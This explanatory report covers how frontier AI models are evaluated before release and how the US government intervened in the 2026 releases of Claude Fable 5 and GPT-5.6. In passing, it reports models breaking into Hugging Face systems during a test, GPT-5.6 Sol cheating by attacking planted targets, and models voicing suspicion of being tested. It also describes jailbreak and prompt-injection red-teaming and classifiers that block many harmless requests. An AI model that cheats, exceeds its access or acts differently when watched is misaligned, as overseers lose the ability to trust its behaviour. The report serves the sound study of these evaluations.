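# Predictable and scalable evaluation of frontier AI models, and the coordination it requires between laboratories and government

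## How frontier models are tested before release, and who tests them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and a few other companies build them. Before releasing a new model to the public, these companies run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals and filters, that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Government institutes and private organisations also test many of these models, usually by agreement with the developer. No law yet requires developers to let outside evaluators test their models, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

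Developers want this process to have known criteria, deadlines and decision-makers, and to keep working as models become more capable and are released more often. The tests themselves determine how much of this is possible.

### What the tests measure

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best. For example, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, built a simulated company network and had models try to break into it.

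A behaviour test measures what a model does when it could do otherwise. In a very simple example, OpenAI gives a model a question that would normally need a web search, turns off the search tool, and counts how often the final answer omits the fact that search was unavailable. A model that is very good at searching can still do badly on this test.

Testers check a model's safeguards by attacking them. They send the model jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get it to do what the safeguards should prevent, and count how often it refuses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests on the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

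These tests need different versions of the same model. Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards for measuring capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that refusals tended to lower scores on several biology tests, so some of those scores came from an earlier helpful-only version. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, stricter for the general public and looser for vetted users. Testers also vary the settings. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran capability tests at the model's maximum reasoning effort to find the upper bound, and safety tests at the lowest settings because most use happens there. A score for "Astra" or "Claude" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the testers had and how they ran it.

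### One model, from training to release

GPT-6 Astra is a good model to follow, because OpenAI published an unusual amount about the weeks before its release.

Testing begins during training. Developers save snapshots, copies of the model at successive points in training, and test several of them. Anthropic bases its final judgement on both the version it intends to release and the trend leading up to it. OpenAI had a further reason to start testing GPT-6 Astra early, because in the summer of 2026 some of its other models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused certain training runs for two weeks. It then introduced "blocking" behaviour tests, which a model must pass before employees can use it, and a period of restricted internal use after that (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

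OpenAI then assessed how dangerous Astra was under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy for severe risks. The framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity describes, roughly, a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because those flaws were already public, Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, a problem testers call contamination. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recent serious flaws. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Human experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

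Under the framework, that conclusion required stronger safeguards, both inside the company and for customers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably, set tighter limits for accounts it considered risky, and added monitoring that can halt a task. It then tested the model again. The tests included regression testing, which replays jailbreaks that worked in the past to check that they no longer do, and new attacks, some from outside the company. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tried 1,810 prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. Given 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

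Frontier models go through a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before the decision to release, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR. A new version can do worse than the last, so a pass does not carry over from one to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's account of Astra's successor, in which the company found that resistance to jailbreaks had weakened and adjusted what the new models would refuse.

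The developer decides whether to release a model. On 1 September OpenAI announced that, under its own framework, it judged Astra's safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Two days later it began giving the model to selected customers, limiting the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a smaller group. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters the same day that some uncertainty remained about how a new model behaves once released, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic also makes its own release decisions, with outside evaluators' findings as one input.

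The developer publishes a system card with the release, reporting test results and safeguards. Developers sometimes revise the card after publication. OpenAI made six changes to Astra's card in the first four weeks. One corrected health scores from a test the company found it had misconfigured, another added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another covered a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it; the errors included charts that bore the wrong model's name. Anthropic also publishes risk reports on a separate schedule, which cover all its models together.

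### Who does the testing

AI companies do most of the pre-release testing of their frontier models themselves. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, and OpenAI's card for Astra consists largely of OpenAI's own tests. In-house teams have the best access to the models, but they also have the most obvious stake in the results.

Private evaluators bring specialist knowledge and a second opinion, though they depend on the developers for access. METR, a non-profit, studies how much work models can do on their own, including AI research. SecureBio, another non-profit, tests models' knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom gave NPR an estimate of a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Before release, the outside testers of the newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, were METR, the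 consultancy Frontier Design and UK AISI, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The US government body that tests frontier models has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share models with it before and after release. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, pointed out that the parties had not published the full agreement, and that the press release did not define which findings would call for action or what would happen if a company ignored one. She also noted that companies would need to know the institute's expected testing times to plan their launches, an early version of the demand developers make now.

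In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*). CAISI continued testing models, and by May 2026, when it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). CAISI was renamed after this order, and by early November it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

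NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its renamed centre almost the same duties as the list of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list mentions covert or malicious behaviour only in the item on foreign adversaries' systems. The centre's stated remit for American models is therefore mainly to test capabilities, which leaves a good part of the behaviour testing to the companies and whomever they invite.

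### Two kinds of certainty

Developers who ask for certainty usually want procedural certainty, which means knowing in advance which models a government will review, who will review them, what criteria they will use, how long the review will take and what the possible outcomes are. In June 2026, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Developers would like to be able to anticipate such requests. A government can provide procedural certainty by writing rules and following them.

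Rules cannot create measurement certainty, which is the confidence with which a test result supports a claim about a model. For example, Anthropic's policy on known biological and chemical weapons sets a threshold based on whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such a weapon. Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 crosses this threshold. Part of the evidence came from specialists who rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Because of this doubt, Anthropic treated the model as though it had crossed the threshold and applied the matching protections. That was a sensible precaution, but it did not make the measurement more certain.

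Tests are also better at showing that a model has a skill than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, it has the skill to do so, but if it fails, the testers may not have tried hard enough or long enough. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI stresses its results are a minimum. Good behaviour in a test is limited evidence in the same way. OpenAI planted tempting targets around very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would cheat by attacking them. At maximum reasoning effort GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that Astra's result does not establish that it would respect every boundary elsewhere. A review meant to clear a model for release has to rely on this weaker evidence, the absence of bad results.

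Two further problems make the absence harder to interpret. First, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often produced statements of suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Second, the outside tester may not have had the model that the public gets. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR worked on an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, which had stronger AI-research abilities than the released version. He also complains that Anthropic does not make clear what higher score would have crossed its next biology threshold. This affects both kinds of certainty, because a rule that requires a review above a threshold is predictable only if somebody can tell where a given model stands.

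Testing is still useful, and has produced important evidence about why models cheat at tasks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat, they are not doing it to pursue a long-term goal.

### Three demands on scale

"Scalable" evaluation can mean three things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

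The most obvious difficulty is the number of models to test. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and its card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and by 10 November it had released Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was a family of three models. Two smaller models followed GPT-6 Astra within three weeks, and OpenAI has since released another pair (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). More testers would help, and so would a rule about which versions need a full review. Anthropic already may skip the most laborious studies for models that do not push the frontier.

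Tests become too easy as models improve, and adding testers would not prevent this. UK AISI spent five months on its simulated network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all twelve of its attempts. A test that the current model always passes is of little use for measuring the next model's progress, so the institute has to build another.

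Tests can also be expensive to build and run. Computing for Zero Energy cost a median of only $168 a run, and the main expense was the five months spent building it. In other tests, the main expense is experts' time. To see whether Mythos 5.1 could make up for missing expertise, Anthropic ran a 16-hour exercise in which five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models, and independent experts graded the results. For another test, Anthropic needed scores from 57 skilled people for comparison. Such studies give some of the best evidence about real danger, but they cannot be done quickly.

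A fixed deadline makes testing predictable but can leave testers too little time to learn about the model. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing Astra before release, but SecureBio received four and reduced what it examined. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A government review on a similar timetable could always finish on time, yet its testers might learn very little. In OpenAI's own testing of Astra, a perfect score raised a doubt that led to a new test. That test and the experts' work led to new safeguards, which also needed testing. OpenAI held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks during this work. Nobody could have set an end date at the start, because each step depended on the result of the one before, and a deadline fixed in advance might well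 have passed before the second test existed.

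## How the US government intervened in the releases of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreigners access, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers at first. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June inviting developers to share new models with the government before release, but agencies had until August to write the procedure. Officials and companies handled both cases through phone calls, letters and meetings.

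### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks without human help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. Through its Project Glasswing programme, the company gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic then added some 40 US software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

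Foreign governments and companies also wanted access. The administration approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The episode still damaged officials' trust, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also traces the administration's first threat of export controls, made a couple of weeks before the order, to this dispute.

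Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict over military use of the company's models. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms barring the Pentagon from using them to control autonomous weapons or conduct domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", a label Anthropic is challenging in court. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, denied that this dispute had anything to do with the export controls.

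On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable's stricter safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Before the launch, Anthropic's own teams, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said at launch that complete resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. It told Axios that the government had explicitly approved the release.

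### The order of 12 June

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in the days after launch. Its researchers found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Sources disagree about how the subject came up. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned it on a call scheduled for something else, and that he told Bessent he was worried about every laboratory's frontier models. A source quoted in Cai and Haslett's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026) said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least one other technology leader also raised concerns about Anthropic's models that week, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s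 crackdown*.

On the morning of Friday 12 June, Bessent met National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials to discuss the model. They first asked to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon, according to a person close to the company, and reached him by phone within 75 minutes. Three calls followed. The officials wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and much less serious than a general failure of the safeguards. Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded. Officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and believed they had proof.

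A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, roughly four hours after Amodei's first call with officials. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had taken both models offline by 10 pm.

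Lutnick had not ordered a worldwide shutdown, and Albergotti (2026) writes in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that Anthropic chose to withdraw the models completely. Anthropic replies that it could not check its users' nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, so it is hard to see how else the company could have complied that evening.

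The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. Sacks wrote that Amodei dismissed the jailbreak as a minor risk and refused to fix it. White House officials called the controls a last resort after hours of asking for Anthropic's help, and Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision, according to Fortune (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company never refused to fix the problem. These accounts may describe the same conversation, since an official who wanted the model withdrawn that afternoon could easily have heard Amodei's defence of his safeguards as a refusal.

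### The evidence about Fable 5

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the attack code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. On this evidence, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concludes that the jailbreak exposed none of the special abilities that had made Mythos a concern.

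If these results are right, Amazon's method gave attackers nothing they could not already get from older models. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result.

The government's worry was still reasonable. Fable's safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous to release, and Amazon had found a gap in them within two days. One narrow jailbreak suggests there may be others. Officials also had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Their reported request in the following days was less reasonable. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, they wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

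The jailbreak also cannot explain the whole order, because Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 too, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to selected partners. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick warned in his letter of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Albergotti's source said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials never mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Amodei may therefore have addressed only part of the government's concern that afternoon.

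Lutnick's letter to Anthropic named a legal category of risk but did not give the facts that put these two models in it. Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials described the jailbreak only verbally. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, also found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary.

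### The legal power behind the order

Lutnick sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

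Neither ground had supported an order like this before. The department had not treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The department also counted using a model over the internet as an export, although its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order applied to every foreign national.

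Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He said the department was relying on powers that Congress never designed for publicly available AI systems. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

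On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what evidence the department had, what would persuade it to lift the order, and who in the administration could decide to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

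Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees export controls, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. His reported answer did not address whether the 2018 act required public notice. Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread, according to S&P Global (2026).

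### Who decided, and what CAISI contributed

The decision was formally Lutnick's. Kessler told the House committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his own bureau had done that analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the department's model-testing centre.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the centre a much smaller role. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested Fable days before it went offline. But according to Transformer, these tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick was apparently less important. A senior administration official gave him more credit,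 telling Axios that Lutnick was "fixing a problem".

The timing fits Transformer's account better than Kessler's. CAISI had tested the model around the time of its launch, but the government acted only after Amazon complained, and then within about a day. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's specialists thought highly of the safeguards that senior officials had found inadequate. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claim, because the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June.

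Anthropic could have foreseen part of what happened. It knew that the administration was willing to use export controls, because officials had threatened to impose them over the telecommunications firm. It also knew, and had said publicly, that testers would keep finding jailbreaks. An administration official complained to Axios that the company released the model anyway. But the government had helped test the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, had approved the launch. No official had published a rule about what jailbreaks would lead to a recall. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that nobody in government had described Fable as a national security threat before the Friday ultimatum.

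### How access returned

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Over the next few days they met Commerce Department officials, and Fall led technical discussions. The first round of talks ended on Tuesday without an agreement. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles, who had both attended the meeting before the order, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

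Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 remained under the controls. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it did not need a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the list at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick also reserved the right in the letter to change the list "at any time".

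He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, about 18 days after taking it down.

Neither side has published a full list of conditions for Fable's return. Working with the government, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging, and sends those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic separately announced four commitments to the government:

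- It will give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and help from its own staff.
- It will quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

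The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. That order of events is well documented, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Lutnick said only that his department had reassessed the risk of diversion and had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Another developer reading the public record could not tell whether a better classifier would have been enough without the four commitments.

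### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return. OpenAI had already shown its plans and the models' capabilities to the government. At the government's request, the company began with a limited preview for trusted partners and told officials who those partners were.

About 20 organisations took part, but OpenAI did not name them. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said it shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback. In practice, the government was clearing OpenAI's customers one by one. Quartz reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he did not consider this sustainable in the long term. OpenAI said publicly that government control over access should not become the default.

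The government had not issued a legal order against GPT-5.6. The executive order of 2 June is voluntary, and Trump had not invoked the Defense Production Act, which President Biden had used to make AI companies disclose safety information. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the government's request, but it received the request while Fable 5 was still offline, so it had good reason to think that refusing might lead to an order against it too. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

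The public also knows less about the government's reasons than in Anthropic's case. No official described a particular jailbreak or a failed test. Quartz attributes the scrutiny partly to the abilities of the top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in coding, biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's own tests had placed Sol below the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

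OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company released the model in phases partly because tests cannot capture every way people might use or combine it. OpenAI might therefore have staged the release to some extent without the government's request, though it would presumably have chosen the first customers itself.

CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. But Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in the decisions to delay the release and then let it proceed. It adds that OpenAI's published card for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, but the published record does not show that its work changed the model. Altman named Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross as the officials who took part, and all three had been on the calls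 with Amodei.

OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic, with two weeks to learn from the Fable case. It restricted access before launch rather than withdrawing a model that customers already relied on. But it still did not know how long the preview would last or what would end it, and on 26 June it could tell customers only that it planned a wider release "in the coming weeks".

### Whether the government approved GPT-5.6

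OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Quartz reported that the Trump administration had approved the broad release. But according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision.

The White House statement is legally accurate. OpenAI needed no licence, so officials had nothing to approve, whereas Fable 5 could not return abroad until Lutnick lifted his order. But the statement leaves out the government's practical influence. Officials had asked OpenAI to hold the model back and had given feedback on which customers could have it. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which they raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them before the wide release, which is close to an approval process.

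Officials are easier to hold accountable when the government approves a release, because Congress can ask who made the decision and what evidence they used. If the government only gives informal feedback, officials can influence a release and still say that the company alone decided.

### The case that the process worked

Both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 reached the public within weeks. Officials had little experience of these decisions and no finished procedure, and the models' hacking abilities worried the developers as well. Fable 5 returned with a safeguard that blocked the reported jailbreak, and Anthropic called the outcome "constructive".

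Altman was more enthusiastic. He told CNBC it was "a very productive process" and that both sides would learn from their first time through it. He said OpenAI made "many changes" after talking with officials, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*).

Altman's praise is somewhat credible because he had objected to the arrangement only two weeks earlier. But he also had reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. OpenAI would need its goodwill for future releases, and he confirmed that the two were still discussing a possible government stake in the company. The 13 days were worthwhile if the many changes fixed real weaknesses, but he did not say in the interview what those changes were.

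The benefits were also uneven. When GPT-5.6 went on general sale, only a limited set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had built for defensive security work. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

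## Why developers ask for a predictable review process

OpenAI accepted the limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, but it did not want to repeat it with every new model. In its announcement, OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, it said it expected the federal framework to set testing standards, timelines and processes, and asked the states to take a consistent approach as well.

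On the evening of the export control order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic therefore accepts, at least in principle, that a predictable process could stop one of its own models. When the controls ended, it added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. Google and Microsoft joined Anthropic and Amazon in drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks, which would supply one criterion for a review.

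People outside the companies have asked for much the same. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls for a "rational, predictable, and institutionalized process". Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, told Axios there was "far too much confusion" about how the White House vets models.

### Five demands

In their statements and their complaints about June, the companies make five separate demands: a known scope, published criteria, a deadline, a named decision-maker, and a way to seek a correction or appeal. A government could meet some of these demands and ignore the rest.

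Developers want to know early whether a model needs a review at all. Under the executive order of 2 June, the director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But the White House does not plan to publish its review framework. This keeps much of the government's approach hidden from companies outside the process, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

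Developers also want to know what a model has to do to pass. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June, Dean Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Ball was joining OpenAI at the time, so he was not a neutral observer. But the Fable case supports his complaint, because officials' reported demands grew from fixing one jailbreak to preventing all of them.

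A deadline should specify when the review ends and what happens if the reviewers have not finished. The executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. This period comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, from the law firm Fenwick, notes that public release typically follows the partner stage. The total delay can therefore be longer than the government's review, and a developer may not know its launch date even if it knows exactly how long that review will take.

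It was also unclear who could end the wait. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request to limit GPT-5.6 came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Officials from Commerce and the Treasury also took part. A White House official later said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A named decision-maker would have to say when the government's concerns had been resolved.

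Finally, a developer that gets a bad result wants a chance to fix the fault and have the model tested again or, if it thinks the testers are wrong, to have somebody else review the decision. In June, Anthropic was fixing the jailbreak while arguing that the jailbreak had never been dangerous, and it had to make that argument to the department that had imposed the order. An appeal would have required officials to put their evidence in writing, which would have been useful even if Anthropic had lost.

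### Why the date matters

A developer makes promises to other companies before it releases a model. On the day it began the limited preview, OpenAI said it would launch GPT-5.6 Sol in July on computers from the chip company Cerebras, which could run the model unusually fast. It planned to start with a limited number of customers while it added capacity. If the preview had lasted into the autumn, OpenAI might have been paying for computing capacity it could not fully use.

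Customers also plan around model releases, and TechTarget tells corporate technology chiefs that their key issue is how the added review could affect release cycles, suppliers' roadmaps and the availability of products they intend to use. Withdrawing a model is worse for customers than delaying it, because they may already have built products on it. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

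The companies also have financial reasons. Tech Brew notes that they are competing fiercely for customers and that many are preparing to sell shares to the public. During an unexpected delay, a company can lose sales to a competitor whose model is available, and the delay is awkward to explain to investors.

OpenAI and Anthropic prefer to talk about cyber defenders, who use these models to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI said the preview kept the best tools from defenders, among others, and Anthropic said defenders need certainty about access. This is fair, because a flaw that a defender cannot find stays open for longer, but a delay also keeps the model from attackers. The argument is strongest for early access limited to vetted defenders, which OpenAI could still offer during its preview. Lutnick's order hurt defenders much more, because it took Mythos 5 away from them too.

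### A fixed delay and an uncertain one

Suppose that one government always takes exactly 30 days to review a model, while another is equally likely to take 10 days or 50. The average is the same:

(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 50) = 30 days

Suppose a developer must be 90% sure of meeting the launch date it announces. It has to allow 30 days for the fixed review but 50 for the uncertain one, because allowing 30, 40 or even 49 days for the uncertain review gives it only a 50% chance of being on time.

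The uncertainty adds 20 days to the developer's plan without making the average review any longer. Half the time, the review will finish on day 10, and the developer will have to wait 40 days with a finished model unless its partners and customers can also move their plans forward. The developer would be better off with a review that always took 45 days, even though the uncertain review takes only 30 days on average.

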